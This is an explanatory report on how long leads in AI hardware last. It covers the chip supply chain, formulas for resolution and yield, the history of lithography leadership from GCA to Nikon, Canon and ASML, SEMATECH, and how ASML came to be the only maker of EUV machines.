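# How long hardware leads last in advanced AI: chip supply chains, equipment makers and state industrial policy

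## What an AI chip is made of and how a lead is measured

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install these chips in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands, and the supply limits how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it. Few firms can design these chips, and fewer can manufacture them. A single Dutch company builds the most advanced machines used to make them. Most of the firms involved are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

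Governments treat that concentration as a strategic asset. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Several allies also apply export controls (rules that ban the sale of goods, technology or services abroad or require a license for it) to chipmaking machines. The effect of such a policy depends on how long the lead behind it lasts, and many leads in the chip industry have come and gone since the 1970s. Comparing them requires some knowledge of the supply chain and a consistent way to measure how far ahead a firm or country is.

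### From design to data centre

Engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia describe the circuit's logic in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then converts the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of three EDA vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, at over 85%. A flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, and going from code to finished layout takes one to two years.

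The layout suits only one manufacturing process. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the designer works within a kit of rules and data that the factory supplies for one of its process nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) that no longer matches any measured size. The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, the foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

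Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material on it, and another machine adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating through a mask, somewhat like a stencil. A chemical bath then opens gaps in the coating, and an etching machine cuts away the material beneath them. The factory repeats this cycle with different patterns and materials, hundreds of steps in all, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them. Inspection machines check the wafer along the way, because a defect costs less when engineers catch it early.

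Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which they generate by firing a laser at droplets of tin. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

ASML is also the largest toolmaker (a firm that builds chipmaking machines) overall. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts its revenue at $27.5 billion, a fifth of a $136.2 billion market, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) expects sales of wafer-processing tools to rise from $129 billion in 2025 to about $162 billion in 2026. Yole Group notes that Applied Materials and Lam Research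 benefit most from deposition and etching. KLA dominates inspection, according to Castellano's *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (2026). Good public figures for each type of tool are scarce. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an anonymous online text, puts the five leaders' combined share of wafer tools at roughly 70 to 75%, which is best read as only a rough estimate. Chinese toolmakers are gaining share, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) still calls it modest.

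A finished wafer is sawn into dozens or hundreds of identical pieces of silicon called dies. An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several dies. The logic dies do the computing. Next to them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The interposer, a slice of silicon underneath, connects logic and memory through thousands of very short wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM in this way, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. TSMC calls its version of the packaging process CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for it.

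Server makers mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks, which a data centre operator then links. The largest installation of 2024, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself.

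The table lists the main suppliers at each step. The foundry shares come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Step | Main suppliers | Share, latest figure | Source |
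|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US-based, German-owned) | Over 85% together, May 2026 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany) | Most of the market together | |
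| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) for older types | ASML 100% of EUV | TechInsights |
| Deposition, etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Roughly 70–75% of all wafer tools, with ASML and KLA | The Machine Behind AI |
| Inspection | KLA (US) | Dominant | Castellano |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4%, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
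| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%; 33%; 18%, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Essentially all CoWoS capacity | Epoch AI |

The foundry figures cover all chips, including old and simple ones, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. The HBM figures show how quickly shares can shift within a small group of firms. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% of that market and Samsung 15%. By October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The same three firms shared the market throughout, and SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so a country can keep its lead even when one of its companies loses its own within a year.

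### Resolution and yield

Two formulas explain much of what separates a leading chipmaker from a follower. The first gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, which is why immersion machines use water. The factor k covers everything else, including the mask, the light-sensitive coating and the angle of illumination. Engineers have reduced k over decades, but it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. For immersion DUV, with k at 0.28 and an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. For EUV, with k at 0.32 and an aperture of 0.33, it gives 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. Strictly, these figures are half the distance from one line to the next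 in a dense pattern of lines.

A factory without EUV can still print details finer than 40 nm by multipatterning, which splits one pattern across several exposures or process steps. This takes time and adds chances for error. On a 7 nm process, one EUV exposure can replace three or four patterning cycles, and a 5 nm process without EUV might need as many as a hundred steps, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). Lacking an EUV machine therefore raises cost and lowers output before it puts an outright limit on density.

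The second formula concerns yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

The formula assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that one defect ruins a die. The average number of defects per die is then the density times the area, and the probability of having none is the exponential above. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of 100 mm² dies, about the size of a phone processor, will work, compared with 45% of 800 mm² dies. A 300 mm wafer fits about 65 of the larger dies, so the factory would get about 29 good ones.

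An immature process also reduces the yield of large dies far more than that of small ones. If the defect density triples to 0.3, the yield of the small die falls from 90% to 74%, and that of the large die from 45% to 9%. AI chips use some of the largest dies in the industry, close to the limit of about 850 mm² that a lithography machine can expose at once. A foundry that makes decent phone chips may therefore be a poor source of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in one Ascend generation to two of about 400 mm² in the next.

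Factories usually get more usable chips than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would, and designers include spare circuits so that a chip can be sold with a faulty part switched off. The exponential is still a fair guide to how fast losses grow with die area.

### Why each step has few suppliers

The fixed costs of making advanced chips are large and rise with each generation. An EUV machine sells for more than $120 million, according to Works in Progress, and a factory needs many of them. On the design side, Kundojjala and colleagues put one set of masks for a leading-edge chip at $40 million and find that design tools for a 3 nm process cost three to five times as much as those for 28 nm. A company pays most of this whether it sells a thousand chips or ten million. The firm with the most customers can therefore spread these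 costs over the most sales and has the most money left for the next generation.

Much of the skill in chipmaking also comes only from production. If a process has 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 61% of dies survive all of them. At 99.99% per step, 95% do. Engineers find the causes of the remaining failures by running wafers and studying what went wrong, so a foundry with many orders improves faster than one with few. Some of that knowledge stays in the heads of the staff, which makes it hard to buy or copy.

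Customers have strong reasons to stay with their current EDA vendors, which keep at least 95% of their customers for core tools each year. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that if a leading-edge chip comes back from the foundry with a fault, correcting and remaking it costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months. A discount from an untried supplier is small compared with that loss. Foundries make switching harder by specifying which programs a designer must use for the final checks, and a designer who replaces one program has to repeat every later stage of the work.

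Customers test each new product even from established suppliers, and a newcomer has to pass the same tests without an established supplier's track record or cash. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker at the time, had trouble with data signals in its newest memory, HBM4. Kwon cites TrendForce's finding that the problem delayed customer approval, that volume production slipped to the third quarter of 2026, and that the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM.

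### Kinds of lead

People who say one country is "ahead in chips" may mean different things. Often they mean performance per chip, usually measured in peak arithmetic operations per second. By that measure, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in Epoch AI's comparison.

A lead in volume is a lead in total computing power produced. Because chips differ so much, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which all affect how much of the peak rate a user gets. A producer with weak chips can partly compensate by making more of them and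 linking them together, but this takes more electricity and more complicated networks.

One company can lead on cost while another leads on performance. Epoch AI has divided the computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although the GB300 is much faster. Governments can offset a cost lead more directly than other kinds of lead, since a subsidy can keep an expensive producer in business for years.

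Control of an input is different, because its holder need not be good at making chips. The Netherlands has no leading AI chip designer and no leading-edge foundry, but its government can decide who receives an EUV machine. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that one country can deny it to others. The most important chokepoint can change within a year or so. Packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. By the end of 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint.

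### From a ratio to years

Where a lead takes the form of a ratio, a short calculation expresses it as time:

years behind = ln(ratio) / ln(leader's yearly growth factor)

If the leader grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap is a lead of ln(10) / ln(2.5), or 2.5 years, meaning that the leader was at the follower's current level 2.5 years ago. This growth rate is realistic for volume, because Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about that fast since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, and at that rate a tenfold gap was a lead of only 1.3 years.

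Converting a gap into years requires the growth rate of the quantity being compared. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the performance of the largest systems into 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved more slowly, doubling about every 2.5 years. A tenfold gap is therefore 2.5 years in the total performance of the largest systems, 4.9 years in performance per chip and 8.3 years in performance per dollar. At the per-chip rate, the 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 is 4.1 years. Epoch AI also gets four years, by comparing the Ascend with the H100 and using the H100's release date.

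Using the result as a forecast also assumes that the follower will grow as fast as the leader has. A follower that starts ten times behind and grows only 1.5-fold a year needs 5.7 years to reach the leader's present level, by which time a leader still growing 2.5-fold a year would be about 180 times its present size. If the follower instead grows fourfold a year, it catches up with that leader after 4.9 years. Governments use export controls and industrial policy (state action to build or keep a particular industry) to change these growth rates, so the assumption is weakest where governments intervene most.

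For a chokepoint, there may be no ratio to convert into time, because a country either can build a working EUV machine or cannot. The lead can instead be measured as the time between two producers reaching the same milestone. The milestone also has to be chosen carefully, because a prototype can come more than a decade before a machine that runs reliably in a factory.

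## How lithography passed from the United States to Japan and then to the Netherlands

Leadership in lithography machines has moved between countries twice. American companies held nearly 90% of the world market in the late 1970s and less than 20% a decade later, according to Pieczulewski's 1995 MIT thesis, *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*. Two Japanese camera makers, Nikon and Canon, took most of that business. They then lost the lead to the Dutch company ASML, which had 53% of the market in 2005 and about two-thirds in 2010, according to Works in Progress.

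### Aligners and steppers

The earliest commercial machines, sold from 1965, were contact aligners. They held the mask against the wafer and shone light through the mask, whose shadow formed the pattern. The shadow was sharp, but the contact could damage the mask and dirty the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains that the gap raised yield but let the light spread, which blurred the finest details.

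In 1973 the American optics company Perkin-Elmer introduced the Micralign, which projected an image of the mask onto the wafer from a distance. Perkin-Elmer's development contract required details of 2.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across a two-inch wafer, which Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip* equates to more than 300 million pixels. Projection was difficult because a glass lens bends each colour of light by a slightly different angle. The Micralign instead formed its image with mirrors, which reflect every colour at the same angle, and scanned it across the wafer. *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries*, a US International Trade Commission report (Fletcher, Puffert and colleagues, 1991), says the Micralign greatly improved the quality and productivity of chipmaking.

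GCA, a Massachusetts company, introduced the stepper in 1976. A stepper projects a reduced image of the mask through a lens onto one small area of the wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. GCA adapted the design from a camera for making masks. The machine could print details of about one micrometre, but Chip History Center's *GCA* credits its success mainly to better overlay, the accuracy with which each layer of a chip lines up with the one below. Early steppers cost twice as much as the alternatives and were considerably slower, according to the industry association SEMI, so they spread gradually. In 1982 Perkin-Elmer still had 33% of the market for exposure machines and GCA only 10%. Chipmakers moved to steppers as circuits shrank, and GCA still had 48% of stepper sales in 1984.

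### Nikon and Canon catch up

Nikon made lenses for mask-making cameras in the 1960s. It proposed to GCA that such a camera could expose wafers directly, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Nikon began developing its own machine in 1976 and brought a stepper to market in 1981. Canon entered in 1979 with an automated proximity aligner. Proximity alignment was an old technology, but the machine was good enough that many chipmakers bought it instead of a more expensive projection aligner or stepper. Canon then applied what it had learned to projection aligners and steppers.

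A Japanese government programme, the VLSI Project, helped Nikon and Canon. From 1976, it brought together five Japanese chipmakers to develop manufacturing technology, with an average budget of ¥17.5 billion ($72 million) a year, about half of it public money. Neither company was a member, but the project ordered prototypes from both. Pieczulewski finds that the payment to Canon covered only a fifth to a quarter of its development costs. The project's specifications mattered more, because the engineers learned from them exactly what five large customers wanted.

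Japanese chipmakers also helped Nikon overtake GCA in Japan. According to an industry account that Pieczulewski quotes, Nikon's first prototype was poor, but chipmakers installed it next to a GCA stepper and spent three or four years working out the strengths and weaknesses of each. Nikon took 20% of Japan's stepper market in its first year of sales. By 1984 it had 60% and GCA had 30%.

Nikon and Canon also improved the lens. Their steppers exposed an area 15 mm square, compared with 10 mm square on earlier machines, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)*. The new area was 2.25 times as large, so a wafer needed fewer than half as many exposures, and chipmakers could print larger chips.

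According to Fletcher and colleagues, American companies' share of world sales of exposure machines fell from 58% in 1982 to 18% in 1989, while Japanese companies' share rose from 35% to 71%. In 1989, Nikon had 38% and Canon 24%. Part of the shift came from exchange rates, because the dollar fell sharply after 1985, which raised the dollar value of Japanese sales. But American sales also fell in dollars, from $240 million to $215 million, while the world market nearly tripled.

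By the milestone measure, GCA's lead was short. Nikon was selling a better stepper about five years after GCA introduced the first one.

### Why GCA fell

GCA was in trouble in Japan years before 1985, when chip sales slumped and its revenue fell by half from more than $300 million. Accounts of the company's collapse usually start with that slump. Pieczulewski quotes a former GCA executive who recalled that by 1980 Japanese customers found the company's stepper unreliable, slow and hard to operate. They had begun to set their own performance standards. GCA knew this but thought that a machine acceptable to American chipmakers should be acceptable to Japanese ones, and it spent its effort on fixes that did not eliminate the faults.

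American customers had similar complaints. The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback* (1993) describes expensive production lines standing idle because GCA machines had broken down. GCA also bought its lenses from other companies, whereas Nikon made everything from the lenses to the focusing controls itself, which gave it closer control over the lenses, the part that most limited performance.

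GCA had already lost much of its customers' goodwill when the slump hit. Japanese chipmakers were taking the memory market from American ones and were eager to work with Japanese suppliers, so GCA was losing sales in Japan while its American customers had less money to spend.

The slump and the Japanese preference for local suppliers affected all American toolmakers, and American shares fell in every major equipment category during the 1980s. Yet in 1989 American companies still sold about as much deposition and etching equipment as Japanese companies, or more. These pressures can explain a general decline, but they cannot easily explain why the American share of lithography fell so much further. The quality of the machines is a better explanation. One American buyer, interviewed for SemiWiki, said that his company bought Japanese steppers because they were the best available and there was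 no real alternative.

Perkin-Elmer lost its place in the market even though it had chosen the technology that later became the industry's standard design. In the mid-1980s it spent well over $100 million on a step-and-scan machine, which moves from area to area like a stepper but scans the image across each one. The effort failed, and Perkin-Elmer sold its optical lithography business to another American company, Silicon Valley Group (SVG).

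Once a lithography company had lost market share, it struggled to pay for a recovery. In the mid-1990s a new machine cost $50 million to $100 million to develop, and Pieczulewski reports an industry view that a company needed at least 20% of the market to survive in the long term. GCA's market share in 1989 was 9%.

### SEMATECH

In August 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the Department of Defense added up to $100 million a year, nearly half of a budget of roughly $200 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas. Only American-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned away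 Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988.

At first SEMATECH bought machines and experimented with them on its own production lines. Around 1990 it shifted towards paying toolmakers to build better ones. Its spending on projects with toolmakers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a total of $233 million. Two members, LSI Logic and Micron, announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and a third, Harris, followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved from developing advanced processes to handing out cash to equipment companies.

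GCA, which the industrial group General Signal had bought in 1988, was one of SEMATECH's main beneficiaries. Dan Hutcheson of the market research firm VLSI Research estimated that GCA received $60 million to $80 million from SEMATECH over five years. GCA used the money to develop a new stepper that many in the industry thought better than anything from Nikon or Canon. In January 1993 SEMATECH used it to make chips with details of 0.35 micrometres, entirely on American equipment.

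Very few companies bought GCA's stepper. Because of technical faults in 1990, GCA had lost contracts that would have been bringing in orders by 1993, and it faced at least two more years without major sales. Some buyers still remembered its machines from the mid-1980s. Others would not depend on a supplier that might soon close, which made its closure more likely. General Signal put the company up for sale, and by April 1993 operations had virtually ceased, the Los Angeles Times reported. The members of the SEMATECH consortium were the obvious customers for an American stepper, but they were not obliged to buy one. SEMATECH's chief executive, William Spencer, said the consortium focused on technology and had never tried to guarantee commercial success.

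American chipmakers regained world market share around this time, and SEMATECH has often received some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow are cautious about crediting it, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was shifting from memory to microprocessors, where American firms were stronger. They tested the narrower question of whether membership changed how much a company spent on research and development (R&D).

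Their data cover 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of SEMATECH's original members. They compared R&D as a share of sales between members and non-members, allowing for each company's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide swings. Membership was associated with a reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, even after counting what they paid to SEMATECH.

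The fall in research spending by SEMATECH's members bears on the case for public money. Spending should have risen if SEMATECH had committed its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it let them share work they would otherwise have duplicated. Sharing is efficient, but companies have good reason to do it without a subsidy.

The estimate is limited because companies chose whether to join, and the method can only show how members changed relative to non-members. The productivity results were too imprecise to support any conclusion. The study also measured chipmakers' budgets, so it cannot show whether the grants strengthened American toolmakers. The fate of GCA is more direct, and discouraging, evidence for lithography.

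### ASML's route to the lead

The Dutch electronics company Philips had been developing a lithography machine since the 1970s. In 1984, as costs rose, it moved the project into ASML, a joint venture with the Dutch equipment company ASM International. ASML started poorly. Its first product, the PAS 2000, moved the wafer table with oil pressure, which was smooth and precise but tended to leak. By 1988 ASM International had withdrawn and Philips was considering closing ASML. Gerd Lorenz, a Philips board member, won ASML more time by arguing that Europe should not depend on Asia for strategic technology.

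ASML lacked the money and skills to make every part of its machines, so it bought major components, including the optics, from specialists, and its own engineers concentrated on fitting them together. This required a modular design. The PAS 5500 of 1991 was less precise than Nikon's machine of the time, but technicians could swap a faulty module on site and restart production quickly. Works in Progress identifies this ease of repair as a key reason IBM ordered the machine.

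GCA and ASML were in similar positions in 1989, with 9.3% and 8.8% of the market. Both had a larger parent and a history of disappointing products, both bought their lenses from other companies, and both had a competitive new machine within a few years. Only ASML's machine brought in a large order from a leading chipmaker in time. Relying on outside lens suppliers may have handicapped GCA, but ASML's success suggests that GCA could have survived it.

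Nikon and Canon remained far ahead for most of the 1990s. Nikon had 52% of stepper sales in 1993, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the two companies' combined share at 70 to 80% until about 2000. Two decisions then helped ASML pass them.

ASML first shipped a new machine layout called TWINSCAN in 2001, according to the anonymous online history *The Globalized Industry*. A lithography machine has to map the surface of each wafer before it can focus properly. Older machines measured and exposed wafers on the same table, so the light source sat idle during measurement. TWINSCAN has two tables and measures one wafer while it exposes another, so it processes more wafers per hour without any change in the light or the lens.

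The other decision was which wavelength of light to use. The industry had shrunk features for decades by moving to shorter wavelengths, and the expected next step, which Nikon pursued, was from 193 to 157 nm. Ordinary lens glass absorbs and distorts 157 nm light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a rare and brittle crystal that is expensive to polish and can crack when heated. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer.

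The resolution formula shows what this gained. Numerical aperture has two parts:

numerical aperture = refractive index × sine of the cone's half-angle

The refractive index is the factor by which a material slows light. It is 1 for air and about 1.44 for water at 193 nm. For a lens with a sine of 0.94, close to the practical limit, the aperture is 0.94 in air and 1.35 in water. With k at 0.28 in each case, the smallest features are:

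- 193 nm light in air: 0.28 × 193 / 0.94 = 57 nm
- 157 nm light in air: 0.28 × 157 / 0.94 = 47 nm
- 193 nm light in water: 40 nm, as calculated earlier

The wavelength of 193 nm light shortens to 134 nm in water, well below 157 nm. Using water therefore improved resolution more than switching to 157 nm light would have, and chipmakers could keep the lasers and lens materials they already knew.

Larger apertures had improved resolution for years before immersion. In 1986 a Canon stepper with 436 nm light and an aperture of 0.43 could print details of 800 nm, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Immersion's 40 nm is 20 times finer. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of 2.3, the larger aperture for 3.1 and the lower k for 2.8.

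Nikon abandoned 157 nm in 2005. By then, ASML could charge $55 million for a machine, while the comparable Nikon model cost $30 million. The profits from this lead helped pay for ASML's long development of EUV.

### Did changes in architecture decide the winners?

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the lithography industry to find out why experienced companies fail at seemingly minor innovations. They distinguished a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit together and affect one another. Engineers who work on a stable design learn which interactions matter and stop thinking about the rest. Their habits, departments and lines of communication come to reflect that design. When a rival rearranges familiar components, the engineers may not recognize the design as new.

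Henderson and Clark collected costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They identified four changes of architecture, and a different company led after each one.

| Generation | Main change | Largest shares of the generation's sales, 1962–1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | First design | Cobilt 44%, Kasper 17% |
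| Proximity aligner | Gap between mask and wafer | Canon 67%, Kasper 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the image | Perkin-Elmer 78%, Canon 21% |
| First-generation stepper | Lens exposes one area at a time | GCA 55%, Perkin-Elmer 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Larger lens, alignment at each area | Nikon 70%, GCA 12% |

The companies that lost their lead had usually invested heavily in the new generation. Kasper, an American company with about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, was the first to offer one that could also work as a proximity aligner, with a gap between the mask and the wafer. The mechanism that sets this gap hardly affects the result in a contact aligner but is critical in a proximity aligner. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly, and when customers complained, it blamed errors in the customers' own processing. When Canon's aligner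 appeared with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of theirs. GCA's engineers later reached the same conclusion about Nikon's stepper. They worked in departments organised by component, and few of them were responsible for how the optics interacted with the rest of the machine, where Nikon had made its improvements.

In a 1993 statistical study of the same industry, Henderson found that established companies invested more than entrants in incremental improvements, and that their research into radical innovations was significantly less productive than entrants'.

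The evidence is unusually detailed but covers only four transitions. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, so their study is not an independent test of how common the effect is. They also accept that other factors contributed to each failure. Kasper, for instance, had rapid turnover in top management and trouble with high-volume manufacturing.

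ASML's rise came after the period their data cover, and it partly fits their account. TWINSCAN rearranged the steps of measuring and exposing wafers. Immersion kept the same light source but changed the link between lens and wafer, so that the water, lens and moving table now affected one another. Nikon's 157 nm project was the opposite kind of innovation because it used new components in a familiar layout. An established company with excellent lens makers would be expected to prefer that kind.

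The theory explains GCA's failure better than ASML's success. By 2001 ASML was already 17 years old and had held about a fifth of the market since the late 1990s. Nikon and Canon kept their lead during the 1990s while the industry was moving from steppers to step-and-scan machines, even though that was also a change of architecture. ASML then kept its lead when it later redesigned its own machines. Its dependence on outside suppliers may have helped, because its engineers' main work was fitting other companies' parts together, so they could not ignore how the parts connected. But fixed boundaries between modules could just as well have made those connections harder to rethink.

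Kulicke and Soffa held nearly all of the very small market for lithography equipment until 1974, then lost it to Cobilt and Kasper. Perkin-Elmer displaced those two, and GCA displaced Perkin-Elmer. All five companies were American, so the United States kept its lead through three changes of leading company. The next successful entrant came from Japan, where camera companies employed skilled optical engineers and chipmakers were expanding fast. ASML, in the Netherlands, had a much smaller home market, and its breakthrough order came from IBM.

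## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

ASML has had no rival in EUV since Nikon dropped out in 2011, though Nikon and Canon still compete with it in the older kinds of lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese researcher, printed the first pattern with EUV light in 1985. American government laboratories and companies then did much of the early work, and the first phones containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Potter (2025), in *How ASML Got EUV*, asks why a single Dutch company ended up selling the machines.

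### From tin droplet to wafer

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. Droplets 30 micrometres across enter a vacuum chamber at a rate of 50,000 a second, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and a much stronger second pulse turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma, which emits the 13.5 nm light, reaches 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's history of the project.

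Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses. Ordinary mirrors absorb it too, so an EUV mirror is a stack of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each about a quarter of a wavelength (3.4 nm) thick. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but at this spacing the reflected waves reinforce one another.

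The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, the light hits about a dozen mirrors on the way to the wafer, so only about 1.4% of it arrives (0.7 to the 12th power). Two more mirrors would roughly halve that share, so designers use as few as they can.

The first mirror collects light from the plasma, and others shape it into a beam and direct it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV light. The remaining mirrors shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. The mask and wafer sit on stages that move in sync, so the beam sweeps across the whole pattern.

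### Mirrors, power and uptime

The first problem engineers solved was how to make sufficiently accurate mirrors. Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, recalls that around 1990 nobody could shape the necessary curved surfaces to better than about 8 nm. An EUV machine needs 0.5 nm or better. Kinoshita ordered mirrors from Tinsley, an American company that worked on the corrective optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. The two it delivered in 1993 were accurate to 1.5 and 1.8 nm.

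Tinsley's engineers believed they could make any surface they could measure. The usual instrument compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam, but flaws in the instrument's optics distort that beam. Gary Sommargren of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took his reference beam from the tip of a glass fibre, where light spreads out in an almost perfect sphere. With better measurement, mirror accuracy reached 0.3 nm in 2000.

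The light source took much longer. The coating on the wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weak source means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour. Kinoshita estimated in 2005 that 100 wafers an hour would require 115 watts of EUV light, while sources of the time produced about 10. Output hardly rose for years. According to SPIE's article, the first signs of progress came in 2013, when Cymer, a company in San Diego, passed 10 watts by adding the pulse that flattens the droplet. By then, customers were openly comparing what ASML had promised for the source with what it had delivered.

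Cymer's engineers eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers began to invest heavily in EUV in 2018. ASML's latest standard machines have 600-watt sources and expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot. Output has risen less than power because a machine also spends time loading and positioning wafers.

In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source by doubling the number of droplets and adding another shaping pulse. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that this should allow 330 wafers an hour by 2030. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) projects that output will eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

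According to Works in Progress, the first prototypes broke down so often that they had no commercial value. One cause was the tin used to produce the light, which splashes onto the collecting mirror and dims it. Engineers from ASML and TSMC redesigned the source to get the same light from droplets half the size, which left less debris and made the mirror last longer. Their goal was 500 wafers a day for a month, or about 21 an hour, whereas a machine running nonstop at 125 an hour would expose 3,000 a day.

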